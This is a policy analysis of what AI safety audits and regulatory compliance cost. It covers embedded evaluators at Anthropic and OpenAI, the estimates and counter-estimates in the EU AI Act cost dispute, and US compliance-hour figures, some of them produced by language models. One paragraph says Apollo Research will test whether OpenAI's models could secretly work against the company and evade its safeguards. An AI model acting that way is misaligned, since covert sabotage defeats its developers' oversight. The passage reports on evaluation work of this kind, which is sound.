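On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. A month later, six employees of the outside evaluator METR had desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from its reports, but can't veto METR's findings.

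At IFP's rate, six people cost $2.1 million a year, not far below the AAL-3 price. They have access similar to an employee's, but fall short of AAL-3 because they cannot see some information and are a single team from one organisation.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, which would cost about $700,000 at the same rate. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could therefore need extra hours to prove each finding that OpenAI declines to confirm.

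In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI has presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A team of 20, a size chosen here for illustration, would cost about $7 million a year at IFP's rate.

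It might be hard to find 20 auditors at any price. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If Apollo hasn't grown since, its team at OpenAI is 30 to 40 percent of its staff. Auditing ten developers with three teams of six each would take 180 people, a large part of the field.

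The estimated prices may hold only while few companies want audits. If demand doubled the cost of an auditor to about $700,000 a year, $1 million would pay for 1.4 years of one auditor's time instead of 2.8. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators couldn't immediately provide the highest level of audit to every frontier developer, though they think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable. They propose accrediting auditors in tiers, training academic researchers to work on audits part-time, and having large professional firms team up with AI specialists. They also suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

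MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the Illinois law's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the required expertise. Brundage and colleagues warn that if governments demand more audits than qualified people can carry out, auditors will cut corners. The price might then stay low, but the audits would be much weaker.

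### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to judge it leniently. The Illinois law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's results. But it lets the developer choose the auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract if its report is harsh.

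Financial auditors often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their annual fees. Small AI evaluators would struggle to stay below that limit. At IFP's rate, Apollo's estimated 15 to 20 staff would cost $5.3 million to $7 million a year. A single $1 million audit would equal 14 to 19 percent of that cost, and a $3 million contract about half. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit may be necessary for AI because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

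Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly as an evaluator, and has discussed pilots with non-profit evaluators that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other major business with the companies they assess. A non-profit that uses its own money avoids this problem, but its work still has to be funded, and a cost estimate that counted only Anthropic's payments would put the price of such an evaluator close to zero.

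Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to get access. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These rules would make auditors more independent but shrink the already small pool of candidates, because many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for an AI company or own shares in one. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let recent employees work on narrow technical questions.

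Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. So could business customers, or a fund run by a regulator or an industry body. A levy of 0.1 percent on a developer with $20 billion in revenue (both figures are invented) would raise $20 million a year, enough for 57 auditors at IFP's rate. The same levy on a company at the Illinois threshold would raise $500,000, about the price of one AAL-1 audit, so larger companies would have to subsidise any deeper audits of smaller ones. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

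## The dispute over the cost of the EU AI Act

Before it proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission paid for a study of what companies would have to spend to comply, and the study started a dispute. The estimated cost to European businesses between 2021 and 2025 ranges from €1 billion to €31 billion, depending on which of the study's tables people add up.

The Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring, choosing between job applicants or deciding school admissions. The typical system in the study costs €170,000 to develop, so these estimates mostly concern ordinary commercial software rather than frontier models.

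### The standard cost model

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the standard cost model, a method that governments use to estimate how much work a new rule creates. The researchers came from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They listed the tasks that each obligation involves, took the minutes for each task from standard tables developed for the German government, and multiplied by a wage:

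*cost per system = hours × hourly wage + purchases and extra staff*

*total cost = cost per system × number of systems × share of the work that firms don't already do*

The wage is €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. The table splits the result into working time and everything else.

| Obligation | Hours | Cost of the hours | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
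|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Total | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The hours from the standard tables make up little more than a third of the cost. The largest item is €12,800 for a fifth of a data scientist's time for a year, which the researchers assumed each system would need.

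Some of the study's prices look low. Most experts at its workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and doubling it would raise the cost per system to about €53,000. The study also budgets for an outside red team to attack the system for 30 hours at €200 an hour, but lists the cost as €5,000 instead of €6,000. It lists penetration testing separately at €5,000 to €10,000, yet the total is only large enough to include one of the two. The estimate omits lawyers' fees, which the researchers found ran from €250 to €1,600 an hour. Twenty hours of advice would add €5,000 to €32,000.

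A cost of €29,277 is 17.22 percent of €170,000, and this percentage drives everything that follows. The researchers had no count of AI systems in Europe, so they divided forecasts of AI spending by €170,000 to get a number of "AI units". A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units and pays twice as much. The €170,000 then cancels out, and the model shrinks to one line:

*annual cost = AI spending × 17.22% × high-risk share × share of the work not already done*

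Renda and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and acknowledged that nobody knew the real proportion. They also assumed how much of the work each sector already did. They put the best-prepared sector, information technology, at half, ranked the others by how heavily they use data, and assumed most of them would catch up over time. Subtracting the work already done cuts the European total by 9 percent in 2020 and by 36 percent in 2025, when the cost per system falls to €18,629, or 11 percent of the system's value.

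With these assumptions, the cost to European businesses from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €1.0 billion on a low forecast of AI spending and €2.4 billion on a high one.

### How €2.4 billion became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a far larger estimate. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The Center belongs to ITIF, an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

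Anyone can get €31 billion from the study by assuming that the obligations cover every AI system and that firms do none of the work already. On the high forecast, the yearly costs for Europe are then:

*€2.7bn (2021) + €3.8bn + €5.5bn + €7.9bn + €11.4bn (2025) = €31.3bn*

The match is close but not exact. Portfolio Adviser quotes Mueller's figure for 2025 as €10.9 billion, so his calculation may have differed slightly.

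CEPS replied in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, which made two main objections to the €31 billion figure. First, the costly obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems. Second, a firm pays the full 17 percent only if it does none of the required work as part of its normal business. Most companies already check that their products are accurate, for example, because customers would complain if they weren't. CEPS also pointed out that the Center had credited these numbers to the wrong document, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Accompanying the Proposal for a Regulation* (2021).

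Mueller stood by his estimate. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission had picked 10 percent arbitrarily, and that the sectors the Act treats as high-risk produce up to 35 percent of Europe's economic output. He said that vague definitions and the power to add new uses to the high-risk list would raise the share over time. He also argued that if the Commission believed companies already met these standards, it had undermined its own case for a law. A Commission spokesperson replied that people's safety and fundamental rights couldn't depend on the goodwill of companies.

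Mueller is right that the 10 percent has little evidence behind it. But his 35 percent is the wrong measure, because the Act regulates particular uses of AI and not whole sectors. In education, CEPS notes, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions, so a school's timetabling software would not normally be covered. Even if 35 percent of AI systems were high-risk, the model would give a cost of €11 billion with no deduction for existing work, so Mueller's defence supports only about a third of his headline figure.

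His point about existing practice is a better argument about the law than about its cost. A law can force careless firms to do what careful firms already do, so that only the careless firms face the full expense. The size of the deduction is still open to question because the researchers never measured how much of the work companies were already doing.

Neither side was neutral. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and CEPS was defending a study the Commission had paid for. Haataja and Bryson, who reviewed both the Commission's analysis and the Center's, call the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist".

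### The €400,000 small firm

The second argument concerned the cost to a single company. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, wrote that the Act would cost a small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Most of this would go on a quality management system, the written procedures and checks a company uses to control how it makes its products.

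CEPS objected that its study instead gave a cost of €193,000 to €330,000 to set up such a system and get one product approved, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. It suggested that the Center had added the annual maintenance cost to the upper setup figure. But the study also adds setup and maintenance together, giving a total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees.

All these numbers are based on figures from Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who told the researchers what a 100-person company would pay to bring a single medical device to market. The researchers showed his figures to a workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded thought them the most realistic. The researchers then treated some costs as fixed and scaled the others by number of employees. The table gives first-year costs, including annual upkeep.

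| Company | Cost of the first product |
|---|---|
| 100 employees, no quality system | €264,400 to €401,450 |
| 50 employees, no quality system | €216,000 to €319,000 |
| 100 employees, existing quality system | €189,150 to €246,200 |
| 50 employees, existing quality system | €159,000 to €202,000 |

The €400,000 figure comes from the study, where it is the top of the range for a company of 100 people that starts from nothing. According to Tech Monitor, the Center's report applied it to businesses with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study's maximum for a company of 50 people is €319,000.

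The Commission also overstated its case. An official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already had quality systems because of product safety law, and so would face no additional costs. But according to the study, a company with an existing system still has to pay for audits, information security and documents. The figures in the lower half of the table may be too high, however, because they include €62,400 a year for someone to run the quality system, and the researchers write that a company with a system would already employ that person. Without this salary, the 50-person company would pay about €97,000 to €140,000.

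A company can use the same quality system for several products, so each additional product adds only the €13,000 to €37,500 for its own documents and review. A 100-person company launching five products in its first year would pay at most about €551,000, or €110,000 per product. Multiplying the €401,450 by five would instead give about €2 million.

### Changing one input at a time

The two arguments are connected, because the study's totals for the whole of Europe leave out the cost of building quality systems. In *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, a news report that ITIF reproduces, Commission staff defend the omission by saying that most companies making AI systems already have a quality system. Mueller says in the same report that his own figure includes quality systems. That may be true of the €400,000, but the €31 billion matches the study's totals with no such cost added.

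The table starts from the study's high estimate of €2.4 billion for 2021 to 2025 and changes one assumption in each row, except the last, which changes two.

| Assumption changed | Cost to European businesses |
|---|---|
| None | €2.4 billion |
| 5% of systems are high-risk, instead of 10% | €1.2 billion |
| 15% are high-risk | €3.6 billion |
| 35% are high-risk | €8.5 billion |
| All systems are high-risk | €24.2 billion |
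| Firms do none of the work already | €3.1 billion |
| AI spending follows the low forecast | €1.0 billion |
| 5,000 firms each build a new quality system | €3.9 billion |
| Every two systems share one set of compliance work | €1.2 billion |
| The extra staff keep working on each system until the end of 2025 | €3.7 billion |
| All systems are high-risk and firms do none of the work already | €31.3 billion |

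The number of firms is invented, and each firm pays the study's upper set-up cost of €292,550. The row on extra staff is calculated as if no system leaves the market.

The high-risk share affects the total far more than anything else the two sides argued about. It accounts for a factor of ten in the gap between €2.4 billion and €31.3 billion, while the deduction for existing practice accounts for a factor of 1.3. The forecast of AI spending got little attention in the dispute, but it changes the total by more than that deduction does.

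The cost of certification is also missing from the table. Renda and colleagues estimated that examining one unit would cost between €16,800 and €23,000, including an outside assessor's fees. If every high-risk unit were examined, as they assumed, this would add about €2.0 billion over the five years. But experts told them that assessors rarely, if ever, examine software this way, and the researchers concluded that it didn't seem feasible with existing expertise. The alternative was to audit the company's quality system, so Mueller had good reason to ask who would pay to build one.

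Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, later argued that the Act's definition of AI was broad enough to cover a great deal of ordinary software. More systems might therefore fall under the law, but they would be high-risk only if people used them for one of the purposes on the list.

### Four totals for the same small company

The standard cost model can give strange results for a single company. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues calculated the cost for an imaginary AI developer four ways in *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the consultancy Intellera. The developer has 150 employees, revenue of about €23 million and a research and development budget of €3.45 million.

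| Method | Arithmetic | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model applied to revenue | 135 units × €29,277 + €16,800 | €3.98 million | 17.3% |
| Standard model applied to research and development | 20 units × €29,277 + €16,800 | €611,000 | 2.7% |
| Software fees and a share of research costs | €146,400 + €138,000 + €16,800 | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from public innovation hubs | €115,900 + €100,244 + €13,300 | €229,444 | 1.0% |

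The first method implies that compliance would occupy about 71 people full-time, almost half the company. Pellegrino and colleagues think the figure is this high because revenue is a poor measure of how much AI a company develops. Revenue also pays for customer support and consulting, neither of which needs a compliance file. The same criticism applies to the European totals, because the market forecasts behind them include professional services and, in one case, hardware. Using research spending instead of revenue lowers the company's estimated cost by 85 percent, although its obligations are the same.

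The first two methods are inconsistent because they include compliance costs for every unit but the cost of only one certification examination, €16,800. If the company had to certify each unit separately, the first total would rise to €6.2 million and the second to about €935,000. If its 20 units instead made up one large product, much of the compliance work might also be needed only once.

The third method doesn't use the model's hours, but its inputs are no more reliable. It assumes that compliance takes 4 percent of research spending, the middle of a range from 2 to 6 percent. Using 2 percent gives a total of €232,200, and using 6 percent gives €370,200. Almost half of the "software fees" are the €71,400 that Cobbaert estimated for upkeep, which covered an annual audit and an employee rather than software. The total also leaves out the one-off cost of setup.

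In the last row, the company saves about €72,000 because public innovation hubs do some of the work, partly at taxpayers' expense. Pellegrino and colleagues recommend involving the hubs early, which could well help small firms.

All four totals also omit the risk management system that the proposed Act requires. Renda and colleagues priced the five obligations in an earlier Commission paper, before the proposal added this requirement. Pellegrino and colleagues left it out to keep the results comparable, but they think the original study probably underestimated the cost because of the omission.

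### A much smaller percentage for much larger models

By late 2023 the argument had moved to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which the 2021 study hadn't considered separately. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the policy organisation The Future Society, put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in each model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules for these models and published the memo shortly before the final negotiations on the Act.

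It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's version of the rules, the most demanding one under consideration, and counted only work that developers weren't already doing. The table shows its estimates for three sizes of model, measured by the number of computing operations used in training. No company had yet trained a model of the largest size.

| | 10^24 operations | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | 10^26 operations |
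|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations by the developer's staff | €362,500 | €507,500 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,000 | €161,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality system | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €457 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance as a share | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, The Future Society assumes that the developer adds five people for three months, two of them researchers on about €425,000 a year. An outside evaluator spends ten days on the model at $3,000 a day and charges another €30,000 for support, and the developer assigns one and a half people to help for a month. The Future Society adds 10 percent to cover a one-in-ten chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. For the largest model, it triples the length of the outside evaluation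 and raises the chance of failure to 90 percent.

The Future Society took its cost estimates for documents (€30,000) and the quality system (€330,000) from the 2021 study. But the €330,000 already includes up to €30,000 for documents, so it probably counted that cost twice. It also applied the cost for a 100-person medical device company to some of the largest technology companies in the world.

In euros, complying costs 28 to 48 times as much for one of these models as for a typical system in the 2021 study. The percentage is far lower because the two estimates make different assumptions about size. Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs grow in proportion to the cost of a system. At their 17.22 percent, bringing GPT-4 into compliance would have cost about €79 million. The Future Society assumed that using 100 times as much computing to train a model less than doubles the compliance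 work. Its assumption seems more accurate for paperwork, but may underestimate the work of testing, because a more capable model can do more things that need testing.

The choice of denominator lowers the percentage further. The Future Society compared the cost of compliance with the price of all the hardware needed for training, including about 25,000 chips for GPT-4, instead of the cost of using that hardware for one model. It argued that developers often have to buy their own chips and are limited by their ability to raise the capital. The full hardware price is a reasonable denominator for asking whether compliance would stop a company from entering the market, but it is less suitable as the cost of a model because the company still owns the chips when training ends. If the company used them for four models (an invented number), compliance would be about 0.7 percent of the cost of GPT-4,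 three times the published share.

Staff costs matter more for the smallest model. The Future Society assumed that every model, whatever its size, had staff costs of about €41 million, half of OpenAI's staff bill for 2022. That is two thirds of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations. A company that spent only €5 million on staff for such a model would spend 3.3 percent of its investment on compliance.

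The estimate of compliance costs is probably too low as well. It has no separate line for the computing power used in evaluations, and its €101,000 for an outside evaluation is well under half of the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues later gave for a limited audit. A laboratory trial with 153 novices, like the one described earlier, would raise the compliance cost for GPT-4 by about half. If every compliance cost were ten times as high, the total would still be about 2 percent of the investment in GPT-4. For the smallest model it would be 12 percent, which is too high to call "negligible", The Future Society's word for these costs.

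### The same figures in 2026

The €31 billion figure reappeared in a headline in March 2026. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who runs the industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, called on the EU to delay the Act's deadlines and exempt some manufacturers from its stricter requirements. Her article never explains the figure, and it repeats two of the Center's other claims from 2021, a 40 percent loss of profit for small firms and a 20 percent fall in AI investment.

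For a company of 50 people, she estimates initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The €320,000 figure is the 2021 study's maximum for a company of that size with no quality system. But she is writing about makers of machinery and medical devices, who, as she points out, already follow some of the world's strictest product safety rules. Many of them probably have quality systems, and the study's range for a company that has one is €159,000 to €202,000.

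The upper figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, another industry group. According to Bonefeld-Dahl's reference, the €600,000 consists of €300,000 for a year's operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Half of this "initial" cost is therefore annual, so adding €150,000 a year to it could count some of the same work twice.

DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the Act costs €3.3 billion a year across the economy. Renda and colleagues' high estimate for 2025 was also €3.3 billion, but it covered the whole world; their figure for Europe was €726 million. The match may be a coincidence. By DIGITALEUROPE's numbers, complying with cybersecurity rules costs 18 times as much as complying with the AI Act.

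These are all estimates of future or typical costs, not records of what companies have spent. Nobody can check the forecasts for 2021 to 2025 against actual spending, because the high-risk obligations didn't apply in those years. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed those obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Each year of delay would save European businesses about €726 million at 2025 levels of AI spending, based on the 2021 study's high estimate. The saving would be smaller if many businesses had already done the compliance work.

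Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a manufacturer that developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, because animals kept setting off a factory's safety sensors and stopping production at night. The manufacturer looked at what the Act would require, including penetration tests and evidence about bias, and abandoned the project. The standard cost model can't capture this kind of cost, because it would record a compliance cost of zero for a camera that never reached the market.

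## Official, industry and language-model estimates of compliance hours

American officials estimate the cost of a rule by multiplying hours of work by a wage, much as the standard cost model does in Europe. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) compared the official hours for three rules with estimates from the language models ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which he asked to act as compliance officers at an affected company. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded that the official figures were probably too low.

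| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Commerce Department | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |

### Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department

Only the Commerce rule was aimed at frontier developers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that September to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Companies developing the most powerful models or owning very large computing clusters would report every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months. They would also describe how they protected their models from theft and give their red-teaming results. A company that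 no longer met the criteria would have to keep filing until it had sent seven reports confirming that nothing had changed.

The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for "between zero and 15 companies". With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per report. If ten companies shared the same total, each would need 500 hours. The bureau didn't convert the hours into dollars. At IFP's loaded cost and 1,800 working hours a year, an hour costs about $195, so 333 hours would cost a company about $65,000. That covers writing the reports, but the red-teaming itself would be a separate and far larger cost.

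Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs the payments company Pundi X, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At $195 an hour, that is 2,900 to 4,200 hours per company, or 9 to 13 times the official figure. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her estimate is probably not based on experience of training frontier models.

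The language models' estimates give little support to either side. ChatGPT's was lower than the bureau's, Grok's was 14 percent higher, and Claude's was more than three times as high.

Nobody can check these numbers against real reports, because the rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished that November. The executive order behind it has since been repealed, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The bureau could have gotten better evidence by asking AI developers how long they spent on the mandatory survey it sent them in January 2024, which covered the same subjects.

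### California's risk assessments

The California rules cover many more companies, most of which don't develop AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed that businesses should assess the risks before using personal information in certain ways, such as selling it or letting software make important decisions about people. In the official cost study, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that each business would need 120 hours in the first year. Their highest total is easy to rebuild:

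*52,326 businesses × 120 hours × $56.40 an hour = $354 million*

The $56.40 hourly rate is a simple average of wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), as if each group did a third of the work. If lawyers did half the work and the other two groups a quarter each, the rate would be about $67 and the total about $424 million.

The 52,326 businesses are all those that the economists expected California's privacy law to cover. Not all of them use personal information in ways that would require an assessment, and the agency treats 100 percent compliance as an upper bound in its preliminary estimates (CPPA, 2024). Behnke and colleagues therefore calculated the cost if 25, 50 or 100 percent of the businesses had to comply, and used the average, $207 million, as their main estimate. Rinehart objects to the averaging and prefers the 100 percent figure. His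 objection is reasonable, because the average implies that 58 percent of the businesses would have to comply, and there is no evidence for that share. But 100 percent is a poor best guess for a rule that applies only to risky uses of data.

The state may also have counted too few businesses. In comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) argues that the state counted only businesses with employees in California and left out tens of thousands of out-of-state companies that sell there. Adding 20,000 of them (an invented number) at the official $6,768 each would raise the total by about $135 million.

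Rinehart also questions the hourly rate, because he expects many small businesses to hire outside specialists. He uses $148 an hour, a figure from a website where contractors share what they charge. The table shows how coverage and the hourly rate change the first-year cost if the work still takes 120 hours.

| Businesses that must comply | At $56.40 an hour | At $148 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (13,082) | $89 million | $232 million |
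| 50% (26,163) | $177 million | $465 million |
| 100% (52,326) | $354 million | $929 million |

The $148 rate is for cybersecurity consultants, but these assessments are about privacy, and California's package requires cybersecurity audits separately. A specialist might also finish in fewer hours than an employee who has never done one. Still, the official rate of $56.40 could well be too low. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reports CMC's criticism that the state underestimated what businesses pay both auditors and employees. If the $56.40 covers wages alone, IFP's multiplier of 1.8 would raise it to about $102, almost exactly halfway between the two rates in the table.

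The hours are uncertain too. The official estimate of 120 hours covers only the work that the new rules add to what the privacy law already requires, and Behnke and colleagues write that the full cost of an assessment would be much higher. They also assume that most of the cost comes with a business's first assessment, which would make their figure too low for a company that needs several. But they make no deduction for businesses that already do similar assessments under European or Colorado law, so the figure may be too high for those businesses.

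The language models' estimates of compliance hours range from 90 to 580, which changes the cost by a factor of 6.4. That is more than the effect of coverage (a factor of 4) or the hourly rate (a factor of 2.6). The cost is $66 million using the lowest values of all three and $4.5 billion using the highest.

Risk assessments are a small part of the package, which Behnke and colleagues expected to cost $3.5 billion in its first year. More than half of that was for cybersecurity audits, and a company's first audit would cost $40,000 to $363,000. Another $835 million was for the rules on automated decisions, which would require businesses to tell people when software makes important decisions about them and let them opt out. For these rules, the economists assumed that a software developer would work four to six hours a day for 60 working days. They based this on their own understanding of the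 rules and on what experts had told them about the other requirements.

All of these estimates are for the draft rules of August 2024. The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to FPF (2025), a privacy think tank. Changes to who must comply could have altered the cost considerably. The agency had considered a less strict version that covered fewer businesses, which Behnke and colleagues expected to cost about 31 percent less.

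### The ten-year totals

Rinehart's largest numbers are his ten-year costs, and they appear to be almost ten times too high. He puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, after discounting future costs by 2 percent a year. But the official first-year cost is $207 million, and Behnke and colleagues expect each later year to cost between $31 million and $62 million. Nine of those later years bring the total to:

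*$207 million + 9 × $31 million = $486 million*

*$207 million + 9 × $62 million = $765 million*

Discounting makes future costs smaller, so it can't explain an increase from $765 million to $7 billion. The table shows four of Rinehart's totals recalculated at the same 2 percent discount rate, with the first year counted in full.

| Rule and coverage | First year | Rinehart's ten-year total | Recalculated |
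|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, average of the three cases | $207 million | $4.4 to $7.0 billion | $0.46 to $0.71 billion |
| Risk assessments, all businesses | $354 million | $7.6 to $12.0 billion | $0.79 to $1.22 billion |
| Automated decisions, average of the three cases | $835 million | $18 to $28 billion | $1.9 to $2.9 billion |
| Automated decisions, all businesses | $1.43 billion | $31 to $49 billion | $3.2 to $4.9 billion |

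The likely cause is double counting. Rinehart seems to have added up ten years of costs, then treated the total as the cost of a single year and counted it ten times. At a 2 percent discount rate, paying $1 a year for ten years, starting now, has a present value of $9.16. Multiplying the undiscounted ten-year sums by 9.16 reproduces all eight of his figures in the table after rounding. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the article carries no correction.

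In the official study, Behnke and colleagues also estimate that the whole package would cost an average of $1.0 billion a year over its first ten years, or about $10 billion in all. That figure should have raised doubts, because Rinehart's totals for two parts of the package add up to between $22 billion and $35 billion.

The same multiplication affects his comparison with the language models. He reports that the hours estimated by Claude and Grok imply a ten-year cost of $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion for risk assessments, about ten times the official estimate. The recalculated range is $4.8 billion to $7.5 billion. The ratio is also too high, because his figures for the models assume that every business must comply, while the official figures use the average of the three cases. When both assume that every business must comply, the ratio is about six to one.

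Most of that gap comes from the later years. The official estimate allows 18 to 36 hours a year after the first, compared with 40 to 150 from ChatGPT and 150 to 240 from Claude and Grok. Over ten years, a business would spend 282 to 444 hours by the official estimate and 1,750 to 2,740 by Claude's and Grok's. Behnke and colleagues assume that many businesses will review their assessment each year and find nothing to change. That assumption affects the ten-year total much more than whether the first assessment takes 120 hours or 250.

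### How far to trust each source of hours

Official estimates have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 GAO review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found that 76 never converted the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The agencies' own reviews had missed significant errors. According to Rinehart, agencies often rely on the judgement of individual analysts, and few people check an estimate once a rule is in force. These are good reasons to distrust any single official estimate, but they don't show that official estimates are usually too low.

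California's estimate of 120 hours came from conversations with people in industry, who should know what the work involves. The study doesn't break the estimate down by task, so readers can't tell which tasks they thought would take longest or how much they disagreed.

Businesses that would have to follow a rule know their own systems best, but they also benefit if a high estimate persuades officials to weaken it, so their totals are less reliable than their specific objections. For example, anyone with data on sales into California could check CMC's claim about missing companies, regardless of what CMC's clients might want. Public bodies can have the same incentive. When California's legislature was considering AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, the University of California's health system estimated that complying would cost it $42 million initially and $24 million a year afterwards.

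Language models don't gain financially from a high estimate, but their estimates may cover different work from California's. Rinehart asked for the hours a company would need to comply, and his account of the prompts doesn't mention subtracting work the company already does. If the models included that work, their estimates should be higher than California's 120 hours even if both are right. The models may also have been trained on text by law firms and consultants, who write much of the published material on compliance and have a reason to make it sound difficult.

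In September 2025, Rinehart tried the method again on AB 1018 in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*. The highest of four models' estimates of the ten-year cost per company was 13.4 times the lowest. The estimates differed at every stage. Gemini used a rate of $150 to $250 an hour, while Claude used about $85 to $110. Grok listed the pay and share of work for four kinds of staff, which give a weighted average of $79.50 an hour, but then used $70 and $65. Gemini listed 19 types of business that the bill would cover, and Claude listed 92.

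The ten-year figures in this second article look inflated too. The highest, based on Claude's hours, is $8.3 million for a company that develops an automated decision system, but the article puts the highest first-year cost at $132,000. Even if each year cost twice that much, the ten-year total would be $2.6 million. Dividing the $8.3 million by 9.16 gives about $906,000, or roughly $91,000 a year, which fits the first-year figure much better.

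Agreement between language models would be weak evidence because they learn from much of the same text. A proper test would involve having them estimate hours for old rules where companies' actual hours were recorded, then comparing their errors with those of the official forecasts. Rinehart calls his estimates "heroic" and presents them as a check on the official numbers. Without such a test, they are mainly useful for finding tasks that an official estimate may have left out.

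California could eventually supply some of the missing records. The draft rules gave businesses 24 months from the effective date to submit their first risk-assessment documents to the state. The agency could ask each business how many hours the work took.

### Hours for frontier developers in New York and California

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, also used language models to estimate the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. The estimates range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a company's first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. At $195 an hour, the first year would cost between $209,000 and $548,000.

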